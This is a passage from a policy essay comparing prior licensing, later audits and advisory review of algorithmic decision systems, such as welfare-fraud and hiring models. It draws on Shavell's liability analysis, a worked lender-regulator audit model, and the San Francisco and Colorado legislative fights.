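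If staff will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how the two perform together, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The city could give its investigators a set of closed cases, half with scores and half without, and count the frauds they found and the honest applicants they cleared in each half. This test could give the city some idea, before launch, of whether high scores make investigators careless. Green still wants monitoring after launch, because people's use of an algorithm can change over time.

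The last step is approval by the public or an elected body. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. San Francisco's 2019 law is similar. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers them. That procedure is weaker than approval because the agency still makes the decision.

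### Harms that individual lawsuits miss

Kaminski describes an algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to select patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm treated them as healthier than they were. This reduced the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Patients who were passed over would have had no reason to suspect it. The pattern appeared only when researchers compared many patients.

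Because of cases like this, many scholars prefer regulating AI before deployment to relying on lawsuits afterward. The harm is spread over many people, and some of it may not have happened yet when a case reaches court. Claimants need expensive experts and may still be unable to show whether the developer, the data or the user was at fault. The economist Steven Shavell also listed the chance that a wrongdoer will escape suit as a reason to prefer regulation. A rule that applies before launch can change the design for everyone, whether or not any patient complains.

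Kaminski has made some of these arguments herself, but she warns that their supporters, including her, have paid too little attention to the consequences of regulating AI as a risk. Such rules handle measurable harms best and can make a policy choice look like a technical one, as the 20% test did for the welfare model. They usually do not compensate anyone. The light rules now common for AI also lack the feedback that lawsuits provide when injured people sue over new kinds of harm. She notes that the researchers who exposed the health algorithm's bias recommended mitigating it and did not ask anyone to stop using the algorithm.

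Her reasons support prior rules in general, including a requirement that companies and agencies write their own impact assessments. They do not show that a regulator also needs the power to refuse deployment. The argument for that power depends on the claim that companies and agencies will not judge their own systems strictly enough.

Licensing could even make compensation harder to get. Tutt expects companies to want federal rules that override state liability law. If approval had that effect, someone harmed by an approved system might lose her claim. Malgieri and Pasquale want licensing to supplement liability rather than replace it, so their version protects people better.

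### Who should decide

These proposals would all require more than a self-assessment form from the deployer, but they differ in which systems they would cover and who would make the decision.

| Proposal | Systems covered | What the applicant must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malgieri and Pasquale | High-risk uses, including hiring, credit and public benefits | The system is lawful, fair, accurate, secure and open to challenge | A regulator |
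| Tutt | The most opaque, complex and dangerous algorithms | The product is safe and effective for a stated use | One federal agency |
| Green | High-stakes government decisions | The algorithm suits the decision and improves it when staff use it | The public or an elected body |

The welfare model might fall entirely outside the remit of Tutt's proposed agency. His sample scale ranks algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain, and a simple scoring formula would rank low no matter how many honest people it flagged for investigation. The other two proposals would cover the model because of what the city uses it for.

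Tutt wants a single agency with some insulation from politics, arguing that expertise is scarce and that fifty states or ten agencies would each have too little of it. Green wants voters or their representatives to decide, because making a tool more accurate does not settle whether a government should use it at all. Malgieri and Pasquale would work through existing European institutions for now, though they accept that the technical standards bodies are not yet equipped to judge civil rights. For medical algorithms, Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, would have hospitals and insurers evaluate products alongside the FDA.

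A law could combine Tutt's expert review with Green's democratic review by having a technical body test the system and a council decide whether to allow its use. San Francisco's 2019 rule had roughly that structure, but the city gave its technical committee only one full-time employee to administer the rule.

### Small companies and old systems

One objection to mandatory review before deployment is that only large companies can afford the testing it requires. Tutt's sample standard for self-driving cars requires 95% confidence that they cause fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even with no fatal accidents, the cars would need to drive about 265 million miles to meet that standard, and few start-ups could pay for that much testing.

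Tutt replies that most algorithms would need no approval, and that one national standard would cost companies less than fifty state ones. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies and suggest that some duties might begin once a system affects more than a million people. But the welfare model, which handles 10,000 applications a year, would take a century to reach that number. Malgieri and Pasquale recognise that a small company, such as a start-up that scores students, can do serious harm, so they favour lighter duties for small companies over exemptions. This would keep small but dangerous systems under review, but would give small companies less relief than the size threshold.

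They also accept that regulators might treat older systems as already licensed. This would favour established companies more than any fee would, because they could keep selling their existing systems while newcomers waited for approval. Green's proposal largely avoids the problem because it puts the burden on the agency that wants the algorithm. But a small supplier might still lose the contract if the agency expected it to pay for the tests.

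### The most capable general models

The same choice arises for the most capable general AI models, which are not predictive systems in the sense used here because developers build them for many kinds of task. OpenAI once called for licensing of powerful models, but policy has since moved towards published safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. As introduced by two House members in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Unlike a licence, an audit or a report does not by itself make a developer wait for permission.

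## The case for later or advisory review

Critics of licensing make two separate claims: that review should come after launch, when there are results to judge, and that reviewers should only advise. The governor of Colorado and the mayor of San Francisco both argued for later review, but neither asked for a reviewer whose findings the deployer could ignore.

### Lawsuits or safety rules

The economic case for waiting usually starts from Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, journal version 1984). Under liability, people sue after a company has harmed them, and the prospect of paying makes the company careful. Under regulation, a public authority sets requirements that apply whether or not anyone has been hurt. Shavell's comparison only partly matches the one between prior and later review, because an inspector who checks systems that are already running is still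 a regulator in his sense.

Shavell gives four factors for choosing between regulation and liability, which Sarel (2023) explains and applies to ChatGPT in *Restraining ChatGPT*. The first is who knows more about the risk. If the company knows more than the regulator about its product's dangers and the cost of precautions, the company should decide which precautions to take and pay for any harm. The second is whether the company could pay, since a company with $200,000 loses no more from a $10 million disaster than from a $200,000 one. The third is whether the company might escape suit because the harm is spread thinly, slow to appear or hard to trace. The fourth is what each system costs to run. A regulator must check harmless companies as well as dangerous ones, while courts hear only from people who say they were harmed.

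A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), formalizes some of this. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The expected cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. But the company's expected cost under liability is *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance it is sued and *y* is the value of everything it owns. The two are equal only if a suit is certain and the company can pay in full.

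Suppose a supplier's hiring software has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of harm, and a $20,000 test would halve that chance. The test would save society $50,000 on average, so the supplier ought to run it. But if the supplier has $200,000 in assets and victims sue one time in four, it expects to pay only $50,000 if the harm occurs. The test would then save the supplier $2,500 on average, so it doesn't run the test.

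Regulation fails for a different reason in the model: the regulator cannot see how risky each company is. It therefore sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones. Combining regulation with the threat of lawsuits often works better. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because the threat of a suit leads riskier companies to do more than the minimum.

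Liability alone is best only when suits are certain and companies can pay for all the harm. If suits are rare enough or companies poor enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. In between, the best policy combines the two. The formula leaves out the cost of running two systems, which might justify dropping one. Even so, it gives less support to relying on lawsuits alone than a list of four conditions might suggest. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reach a similar result for AI whose side effects are highly uncertain. In their model, neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself, but when testing is cheap, compulsory testing plus liability comes close to the best outcome, even if developers cannot pay for all the harm.

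### A hiring model and a benefits model

Sarel finds that, for ChatGPT, knowledge and running costs favour liability over regulation. Ability to pay also favours liability if the developer has enough money, but the chance of escaping suit favours regulation. These four conditions lead to different conclusions for an employer's hiring model and a city's benefits model.

A hospital knows better than any regulator what makes a good nurse, and this is a reason to rely on liability if the hospital helped design its model. A small firm that buys screening software off the shelf may know very little about it. Shavell extends his formula to dangers that only the regulator knows about, and finds that companies which underestimate them take too little care even when they expect to pay. A city knows its own rents and applicants, but it may build only one fraud model in a decade, while a national regulator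 could have seen the same fault in a dozen other cities.

A five-person software supplier probably can't pay damages that a national retailer could. Contracts can also shift the cost to another party, but Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that Colorado's new law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decision technology. Employers and suppliers will therefore find it harder to pass on that cost, though a bankrupt supplier still won't be able to pay. Cities rarely run out of money, but American governments often have legal immunity or caps on damages. When a city does pay, the money comes from taxpayers and usually not from the official who chose the model, whereas Shavell's formula assumes that whoever decides how much care to take also cares about the cost of damages.

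The weakness of liability in hiring is that those responsible for harm may never be sued, because a rejected applicant cannot see how the software treats everyone else. A benefits claimant at least knows when her payments stop, and she can usually appeal. But a successful appeal may restore the payments without compensating her for an eviction, and few people on benefits can hire a lawyer. An honest benefits applicant whom the city investigates and clears may have almost nothing to sue for. Sarel adds that when a system keeps learning, the version that did the harm may be gone before a court looks at it. A supplier that retrains its hiring model every month creates the same problem unless it keeps the old versions.

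The clearest difference between hiring software and city benefits models is the cost of running a review program. Thousands of employers use screening software, and a regulator that reviewed every installation would spend much of its time on harmless ones. It could save effort by reviewing each widely sold product once. A city has only a few benefits models, and each affects thousands of people. A $50,000 review of the welfare model would cost $5 per applicant in its first year. Sarel also thinks regulating ChatGPT would be expensive because its developer could move its servers abroad, which a city welfare office cannot do.

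| Condition | Hiring model | Benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Favours liability, less so for bought-in software | Unclear |
| Ability to pay | Favours liability for large employers only | Favours regulation where immunity or caps apply |
| Chance of escaping suit | Favours regulation | Favours regulation, though claimants can appeal |
| Running costs | Favours liability | Favours regulation |

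The case for reviewing a model only after launch is therefore fairly good for a large employer that built its own, provided someone can detect the harm. The case is poor for the benefits model, because a lawsuit is less of a threat to its deployer and review would cost little per person.

### The cost of waiting

Prior review also delays useful systems for the people they would help. Suppose a city builds a model that would find 1,200 families a year who qualify for food aid but have never claimed it. A six-month review leaves 600 of them waiting, and they won't complain because they don't know about the model. Supporters of prior review often point out that victims of a biased system don't know they are victims, and the same is true of people who lose out through delay.

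London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, argued mainly that the technology part of Proposition E would avoid delay. In *Mayor London Breed Announces Safer San Francisco Ballot Measure*, she objected to "putting up barriers to new technologies", and her office said that waiting for the Board of Supervisors' approval would cause "unnecessary delay". The announcement described a pilot of "up to one year", which understates what the measure allows. According to Local News Matters' *San Francisco mayor proposes public safety ballot measure* (2023), Supervisor Matt Dorsey said that San Franciscans deserved police with the same surveillance technology as police in every other California county, and called the restrictions in his district "a fentanyl dealer full-employment act".

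Breed's announcement gives no figure for how long approvals took or how many crimes a delayed device would have prevented. Crime was also already falling under the old rule. Her office reported in *Mayor London N. Breed on the Passage of Prop E* (2024) that property crime in February 2024 was 29% lower than a year earlier. New devices might have reduced crime further, but the decline makes it harder to argue that the old rule was causing a crisis.

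That August, *San Francisco's New Public Safety Drone Program Leading to Arrests*, published by the City of San Francisco, credited police drones with arrests and criminal charges. Those arrests are weak evidence for the one-year rule, because some might have happened without a drone and state law required approval for drones anyway.

The vote does not clearly show what residents thought about delay. Mission Local (2024) reported that most of the attention had gone to police chases and the powers of the Police Commission, which the same measure changed. Opponents did raise the technology rules, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation said the measure would give police free rein to use unproven and dangerous technology, according to KTVU's *SF mayor pushes for ballot measure to broaden police powers*.

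The best reply to the delay argument is that waiting does harm only if the system works, and nobody can be sure of that before testing it. If the food-aid model mostly sends letters to families who don't qualify, six months without it does little harm. A city can also shorten a review without abolishing it. In San Francisco, a second full-time employee to administer the law might have cut the delay more cheaply than a ballot measure. A deadline would help too, as long as the law also specified what happens if the review misses it.

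### Paperwork and small companies

In Colorado, the complaint was more about cost than delay. An impact assessment may cost a company with 60 employees and three jobs to fill nearly as much as it costs a company with 20,000 employees, which can spread the price across thousands of hires. In May 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business federation, asked Governor Jared Polis to veto Senate Bill 24-205, partly for this reason. It warned that the bill could stop small businesses from using tools that help them compete with larger ones, and said many were already avoiding AI because of legal worries. Its letter does not estimate the cost of an assessment, and its survey figures cover AI in general, while the bill targeted important decisions about people.

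Polis signed the bill, but within a month he joined the attorney general and the bill's Senate sponsor in a public letter promising to change it. The three said local businesses feared that a broad definition of AI, combined with duties to disclose information in advance, would make costs prohibitively high. They wanted to concentrate the duties on developers of high-risk systems and relieve smaller companies that only use software they buy. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that they also wanted the attorney general to enforce the law after the fact, which would mean later review backed by penalties.

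The pressure continued for two years. In *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), TechFreedom asked legislators to pause the act and focus it on "real risks". Colorado mayors complained about implementation costs when budgets were tight, according to Complete Colorado (2026), an outlet with free-market leanings. When the replacement passed in May 2026, a spokesperson said Governor Polis looked forward to "making Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Governor Polis praises 'nation-leading' AI bill, pledges to sign* (2026). After signing it, Polis called it "a model for the rest of the country", The Center Square reported in *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026).

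The old act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), already exempted some small companies from doing their own assessments. A deployer was exempt if it had fewer than 50 full-time employees, did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on any assessment the developer had supplied. A small company using standard screening software would probably have qualified. The paperwork argument is stronger for companies just above the size limit and for small ones that train a system on their own data.

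Dropping the assessments did not end the complaints. In Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the Chamber asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, an analysis of the costs, and a chance for businesses to fix violations before enforcement. It also objects to giving people the final score or rank a system assigned them, because they might use it to work out how the system operates and cheat it.

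These requests affect whether later enforcement would make companies careful. A rejected applicant who cannot see her score has less evidence for a complaint, and a company that can wait for a warning before fixing its software has less reason to test it beforehand. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. An employer that never tested its software, and so never learned that it rejects too many applicants born abroad, might well fall outside that description.

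### Judging results instead of tools

A prior-review rule can also harm people by delaying software that would make fewer mistakes than the people now making the decisions. Suppose an employer's recruiters wrongly reject 120 of every 1,000 qualified applicants born abroad, and new software would wrongly reject 90. If the employer must wait a year to use the software, 30 more of every 1,000 are wrongly rejected during that year. A rule against discriminatory results would apply to both the recruiters and the software, and would not restrict a scheduling tool that harms nobody. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, made a version of this argument in Colorado when it said that legislators should strengthen existing civil rights law, because a law about AI alone would not address discrimination offline. In a letter asking for a veto, it added that innovation needs room for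 experiment.

But somebody has to measure the results, and if employers have no duty to test, they and their applicants may never learn either number. The Public Interest Coalition proposed that Colorado legislators require companies to test their systems for validity and for the risk of breaking civil rights law, and let consumers and local district attorneys sue. This is close to the combination of regulation and liability that is usually best under Shavell's formula. The proposal would still treat software more strictly than recruiters, unless the law also made employers measure recruiters' decisions.

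### Reviewers who can only advise

Shavell's reasoning does not support an advisory panel without lawsuits or penalties behind it. In his formula, a company that faces no chance of a suit (*q* = 0) spends nothing on care, and he uses that case to prove that regulation is better when suits are rare enough. Such a panel leaves the company in the same position, apart from its fear of bad publicity. The case for it has to rest on a different argument, usually that it encourages candour.

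Suppose an analyst in the welfare office notices in the second month that the model is flagging surprisingly many applicants born abroad. If the review panel can switch the model off, her manager may keep quiet until he has an explanation. He risks less by asking an advisory panel for help at once, when the repair might take only a week. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on AI agents, argues similarly that immunity from liability "in principle" encourages companies to be fully open, so that others can act before harm occurs.

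The fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from looking for faults, because having known about a danger and done nothing can count against it in court. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability may stop developers of the most capable general AI models from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, but concludes that government or neutral experts should regulate those developers in advance. The concern that liability discourages candour can therefore support mandatory prior review as well as advisory review.

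Aviation is the usual example of letting people report mistakes without punishment. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent in well over a million reports, which shows that people will admit mistakes to a body that cannot punish them, though not how many mistakes they leave unreported.

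The waiver is valuable to pilots only because the FAA could otherwise punish them, so a city that abolished every penalty for a bad model could not offer a similar incentive. The FAA also certifies airliners before they carry passengers, and the reporting scheme did not replace that approval. The aviation example is therefore better evidence for adding a confidential adviser to a binding system than for making the whole system advisory.

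Police ethics committees resemble the welfare case more closely, because they review an organisation's plans rather than one person's mistake. West Midlands Police in England takes proposed data tools to a committee that advises the force and publishes its minutes. Finding out whether the lack of a veto makes the force more candid would require comparing what it tells this committee with what a similar force tells a committee that can reject proposals.

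An adviser without legal power relies mainly on publicity, which complicates the candour argument, because NASA gets frank reports by promising confidentiality. If the welfare panel publishes the manager's admission, newspapers and applicants' lawyers can use it, and the next manager will probably say less. If the panel keeps the admission secret, the office can ignore the advice with little consequence. Having one body hear admissions and another enforce the rules, as aviation does, eases the conflict for offices that want help. But an office that would rather not know whether its model is biased can avoid the adviser, so the enforcer would have to make it check.

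## Does timing matter if the sanctions stay?

Proposition E moved San Francisco's review of new police devices to after deployment but left the Board of Supervisors its power to refuse them. Such a change may weaken protection only slightly if the threat of a later penalty makes deployers behave as they would have under prior review. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, explore this possibility with a small model of a lender and a financial regulator. In their example, auditing the lender after deployment controls it as well as auditing it beforehand, at a quarter of the cost.

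### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

Rule timing is the stage of a system's life that a rule governs, and scrutiny timing is the stage at which someone checks whether the deployer obeyed the rule. Gillis and colleagues divide a system's life into three stages: before the developer trains the model, between training and deployment, and after deployment.

A reviewer can check compliance with a rule at the stage the rule governs or later, but not earlier. Suppose the city bans the use of applicants' place of birth in its welfare-fraud model. The ban governs the stage before training, because it limits the data the developer may use. The city could check compliance when the developer asks for the records, when the finished model arrives, or two years later when an applicant complains. If the city instead required similar error rates for each group on old cases, it could test the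 finished model before launch or a stored copy afterwards. If it capped the number of honest applicants actually investigated, it could check compliance only after deployment.

US discrimination law often reviews a decision after its results are known. If an employer's screening tool selects men more often than women, that gap can lead to a case. The employer may then have to show a business justification for the tool, which depends on what the tool was meant to predict. Proposition E changed when scrutiny happens under the Board's rule. Colorado instead repealed the duty to assess a system, so a later reviewer has no such duty to enforce.

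Gillis and colleagues see the most promise in rules that apply between training and deployment. A rule fixed before training cannot reflect what the data show, while a rule about results can punish a deployer for bad luck. Before deployment, a regulator can test a trained model on any number of invented customers. Human decisions often have no such stage, because nobody can fully describe a loan officer's judgment and test it before she meets a customer.

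### A lender that prefers the risky model

The lender in the example chooses one of three models. With the risky model, the lender gives credit to many people, and with the conservative model, only to very safe borrowers. The imprecise model adds needless errors. The lender's profit depends on whether the economy then does well or badly.

| Lender's profit | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
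| Risky model | 6 | 2 |
| Conservative model | 4 | 1 |
| Imprecise model | 2 | 0 |

The regulator also wants people to get credit, but it worries about borrowers who cannot repay in bad times. Its values are in arbitrary units, like the lender's.

| Regulator's value | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Risky model | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative model | 2 | 2 |
| Imprecise model | 1 | 0 |

Neither the lender nor the regulator wants the imprecise model, so they disagree only about the risky and conservative ones. The lender always earns more from the risky model. The regulator prefers the risky model in good times and the conservative one in bad times.

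Before choosing, the lender learns from its training data whether bad times are certain. There is a 1/4 chance that they are. If not, the data are favorable, and the chance of good times is 2/3. Overall, the probability is 1/2 for good times, 1/4 for bad times after favorable data, and 1/4 for bad times that the data showed were certain.

After hopeful data, the risky model is worth 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 1 = 3 to the regulator and the conservative model is worth 2, so the regulator, like the lender, wants the risky model. They disagree only after a clear warning, and a good rule would change the lender's choice only then.

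### What each kind of rule achieves

With no rule, the lender always uses the risky model, which gives the regulator 5 in good times and −1 in bad times. Each occurs half the time, so the regulator averages 2. Banning the risky model also gives the regulator 2, because the conservative model is worth 2 in both good and bad times. The ban prevents the harm in bad times but also stops the lending that would have helped people in good times.

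Suppose the regulator instead waits and punishes every bad outcome, which here means any use of the risky model in bad times. A heavy punishment, such as shutting the lender out of future business, reduces the lender's payoff to −6. After hopeful data, the lender then expects 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 6 = 2 from the risky model and 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3 from the conservative one. It chooses the conservative model even when the regulator would prefer the risky one, so the regulator gets 2 again.

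A lighter punishment that reduces the lender's payoff to 0 works better. After hopeful data, the risky model brings the lender 4 on average and the conservative model 3. After a clear warning, the risky model brings 0 and the conservative model 1. The lender therefore makes the choice the regulator wants in both cases, which is worth 2.75 to the regulator without any audit. However, the regulator has to set the penalty within a certain range, and still punishes lenders who made a reasonable choice and were unlucky.

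An audit can distinguish bad luck from a bad decision because the auditor looks at what the data showed when the lender chose its model. Let *c* be the cost of an audit to the regulator. If the regulator audits the lender before deployment, it can allow the risky model after favorable data and require the conservative one after a clear warning. The regulator's average is then 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 2 − *c* = 2.75 − *c*. This is better than no rule as long as an audit costs less than 0.75.

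The regulator can also apply the same rule after deployment, auditing only when the risky model has led to a bad outcome. If the audit shows that the lender ignored a clear warning, the regulator cuts the lender's payoff to −6. The lender prefers the payoff of 1 from the conservative model, so it obeys the rule. Bad outcomes then occur only when hopeful data prove wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. The regulator's average payoff is 2.75 − *c*/4.

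| Rule | Model after hopeful data | Model after a clear warning | Regulator's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Risky | Risky | 2 |
| Ban on the risky model | Conservative | Conservative | 2 |
| Heavy punishment of bad outcomes | Conservative | Conservative | 2 |
| Audit before deployment | Risky | Conservative | 2.75 − *c* |
| Audit after a bad outcome | Risky | Conservative | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

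If an audit costs 0.4, the regulator gets 2.35 from prior review and 2.65 from later review. Borrowers get the same loans either way, and later review is better for the regulator only because it happens less often.

Both kinds of audit work only if the regulator can tell the risky model from the conservative one. A complex model may be too hard to inspect in full, so the lender may supply a summary instead. If the summary describes general behaviour, in which the two models look alike, the audit is useless no matter when it takes place.

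A very cautious regulator might still choose the ban, as Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) noted in an earlier draft, also called *Regulating Algorithms*. Under either audit, promising data are sometimes misleading and the regulator then gets −1, while the ban guarantees 2.

The later audits in the example never find a violation, because the lender obeys the rule and every audited decision turns out to be honest but unlucky. The regulator must still pay for them, since the lender obeys only because it expects an audit. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator commits to these audits in advance. A real agency with a small budget would be tempted to skip audits that never find anything, so the result depends on how often regulators actually enforce their rules.

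### If the lender can ignore the audit

Gillis and colleagues do not consider an advisory audit. The calculations in the rest of this part extend their example and are not theirs.

If nothing happens to a lender that ignores the auditor, the lender always uses the risky model. The regulator's payoff is then 2, the same as with no rule, minus the cost of the audits. That comes to 2 − *c* with audits before deployment and 2 − *c*/2 with audits after bad outcomes, because bad outcomes now occur half the time.

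| | Before deployment | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Binding audit | 2.75 − *c* | 2.75 − *c*/4 |
| Advisory audit | 2 − *c* | 2 − *c*/2 |

With *c* at 0.4, a legislature that replaces binding review before deployment with advisory review afterward lowers the regulator's value from 2.35 to 1.8. Changing only the timing would raise it to 2.65, while making the review advisory without changing its timing would lower it to 1.6. In the model, the loss therefore comes entirely from making the review advisory, and the later timing offsets a little of it by saving on audits.

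Advice has some effect if bad publicity hurts the lender. After a clear warning, the lender gains only 1 by choosing the risky model, so a published report that was certain to reduce its payoff by more than 1 would deter it.

The number of faults a reviewer finds is also a poor measure of its value here. The later binding auditor finds no violations because the threat of sanctions has already prevented them, while the later advisory auditor prevents none and finds a violation in half of its audits.

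### How often a regulator has to check

A regulator that can punish violations doesn't have to audit every bad outcome. After a clear warning, the lender gets 2 from the risky model if it isn't audited and −6 if it is. With an audit probability *p*, it expects 2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 2 − 8*p*. The conservative model gives it 1, so the threat deters it from using the risky model when *p* is above 1/8. If being caught leaves the lender with 0 instead of −6, it expects 2 − 2*p* from the risky model, and *p* must be above 1/2.

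In general, a sanction deters rule-breaking only if the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule divided by the loss from being caught. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use the same kind of ratio to study people who might understate their savings to qualify for benefits. They prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the auditor worse off. The ratio also applies to a benefits office that might hide a fault in its model.

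With the heavy penalty, the regulator could audit one bad outcome in seven and reduce its average cost to *c*/28. It could not save money by auditing only some launches in advance if those audits only block a forbidden model. A blocked lender switches to the conservative model and earns 1, as if it had obeyed from the start, so it loses nothing by trying the forbidden one. Auditing one launch in seven would stop only one in seven violations, unless the regulator also fined lenders for trying.

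Weak penalties reverse this advantage. If a caught lender still ends up with a payoff of 1 or more, no amount of later auditing will deter it. Uncertainty can weaken a penalty too. Suppose a warning in the data still leaves a 40% chance of good times, and the worst the regulator can do is reduce the lender's payoff to 0. The regulator prefers the conservative model, which is worth 2 to it, to the risky one, which is worth 1.4. But even if the lender is sure to be punished in bad times, it expects 2.4 from the risky model and 2.2 from the conservative one. A prior audit works here because the regulator can forbid the risky model. Gillis and colleagues likewise recommend enforcement before deployment when there is little room to punish afterwards.

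### Mistakes that a penalty does not deter

The lender in the example understands its data and breaks the rule only if that is profitable, but many violations have other causes. *Post-implementation review* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, repeats a standard list of causes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Organisations may fail to comply because they do not know or understand the rules, are unwilling to follow them, or are unable to. The lending example covers only unwillingness.

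Extending the example again, suppose the lender honestly mistakes every clear warning for hopeful data. It expects any audit to clear it, so the penalty doesn't deter it and it always uses the risky model. Later binding review is then worth only 2 − *c*/2, the same as later advice. Prior review by an auditor who reads the data correctly is still worth 2.75 − *c*. With *c* at 0.4, prior review is now better, at 2.35 compared with 1.8. It remains better as long as the lender misreads more than about 35% of the warnings.

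Prior review has this advantage only if the reviewer notices what the lender missed. Even then, the reviewer might not need the power to refuse. If an adviser explained the warning before launch and the later penalty remained, the lender would know that the risky model would be punished and would choose the conservative one. Shavell (2003) similarly argues in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* that early intervention is attractive when only the state knows of a danger, unless it can tell people about it.

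Overconfidence causes a similar problem. A lender that puts the chance of bad times at 10% expects 4.8 from the risky model, even if its payoff in every bad outcome is −6, and only 3.7 from the conservative one. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that taxing developers for expected harm falls short of the best outcome when they disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes. In their solution, the regulator chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. A trial of a welfare model on real applicants could harm some of them before that decision.

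### Harm that cannot be undone

If the threat of a penalty works perfectly, permanent harm is no reason to prefer prior audits, because the lender makes the same loans under both kinds of audit and the same borrowers get into trouble. Permanence matters when the threat fails, because fining the lender does not give a family back the home it lost to a loan it could not repay. This reason for prior review grows stronger the more often lenders misjudge their models or disregard penalties.

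But some information about harm appears only once a system is in use, and the lending example leaves out what a regulator might learn from it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies this problem when stopping an activity is costly. It examines how best to combine prior and later review, and when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares prior authorisation with withdrawal and liability, and concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever the law uses it. The value of learning from use is therefore a reason against very strict prior review, even where harm is hard to undo.

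### Fines on public agencies

In an open letter to public bodies, the ICO (2022) doubted that large fines alone deter them as well as they deter companies. Fines come out of service budgets, so people affected by a breach "get punished twice". The ICO began a two-year trial of fining public bodies only for the worst breaches and relying more on public reprimands.

According to its own review, the ICO imposed four fines on public bodies during the trial, totalling £1.2 million. It estimates that the total could have reached £23.2 million without the new policy. More than a third of regulators in the European Economic Area never fine public bodies, about a third reduce the fines, and the rest treat public bodies like anyone else.

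The trial gives some support to the idea that publicity can replace fines. Most of the 22 central government data protection officers who answered a survey thought published reprimands were an effective deterrent, and one workshop participant called public criticism "much more significant than a fine". But several officers elsewhere in the public sector, including in local government, said the weaker threat of fines made it harder to get resources or keep colleagues interested in compliance, which suggests that fines had some effect on those bodies. The evidence is mostly opinion, and it concerns data protection in general rather than predictive systems.

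The ICO has kept the policy, and it also tries to reach public bodies sooner. Its *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) says that early advice can prevent breaches and costly changes later. The ICO can also take a problem to senior officials or to Parliament, so a public body may have more to fear than the fine. Where those pressures are weak, the case for binding prior review is stronger for a public agency than for a lender that pays its own penalties.

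### Bad outcomes that nobody sees

In the lending example, the regulator starts the later audit when it sees a bad outcome, and seeing one costs it nothing. That is plausible for unpaid loans, because a lender counts them anyway. But wrongly investigating a welfare applicant may leave no comparable sign, and a gap between groups will never trigger an audit if nobody measures it. The city could fix this by reviewing the model on set dates, but it would then lose much of the saving that made later review attractive.

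The auditor must also find out what the data showed when the lender chose its model. If half the records are missing, she can prove at most half the violations. A penalty that leaves a caught lender with 0 would then fail even if she audited every bad outcome, because it works only when the chance of being caught is above 1/2. A dishonest lender would have a reason to lose its records. The regulator could treat missing records as a violation in itself, though that requires a clear duty to keep them. Prior review largely avoids the problem because the data and the model are still available.

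A large bank that understands its models, keeps good records and fears its regulator resembles the lender in the example. Moving its review to after deployment would probably reduce protection only slightly and might save money. But a welfare office that has never measured its error rates may not know that its model is biased. Its officials may have little to fear from a fine, and the applicants it wrongly investigates may never appear in its statistics. Timing matters for such an office, even if a conversion leaves every legal penalty in place, because its errors are unintended and the sanctions are weak.

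## Can a system still be stopped once it is in use?

A reviewer who finds a fault in a running system still has to get somebody to switch it off. Supporters of review before deployment argue that stopping a system becomes harder the longer it runs, because money, jobs and reputations come to depend on it. Switching off software takes much less work than demolishing a bridge, so the difficulty must come mainly from the organisation that uses it.

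### What changes after launch

Suppose the city expects its welfare-fraud model to save $900,000 over three years. The model would cost $400,000 from a supplier, plus $200,000 for retraining investigators and moving records, so before signing anything the city expects to come out $300,000 ahead. If a reviewer shows at this stage that the harm to honest applicants outweighs that $300,000, the city should not go ahead. Putting a dollar value on harm is crude, but a council weighs harm against savings whether or not it writes down a number.

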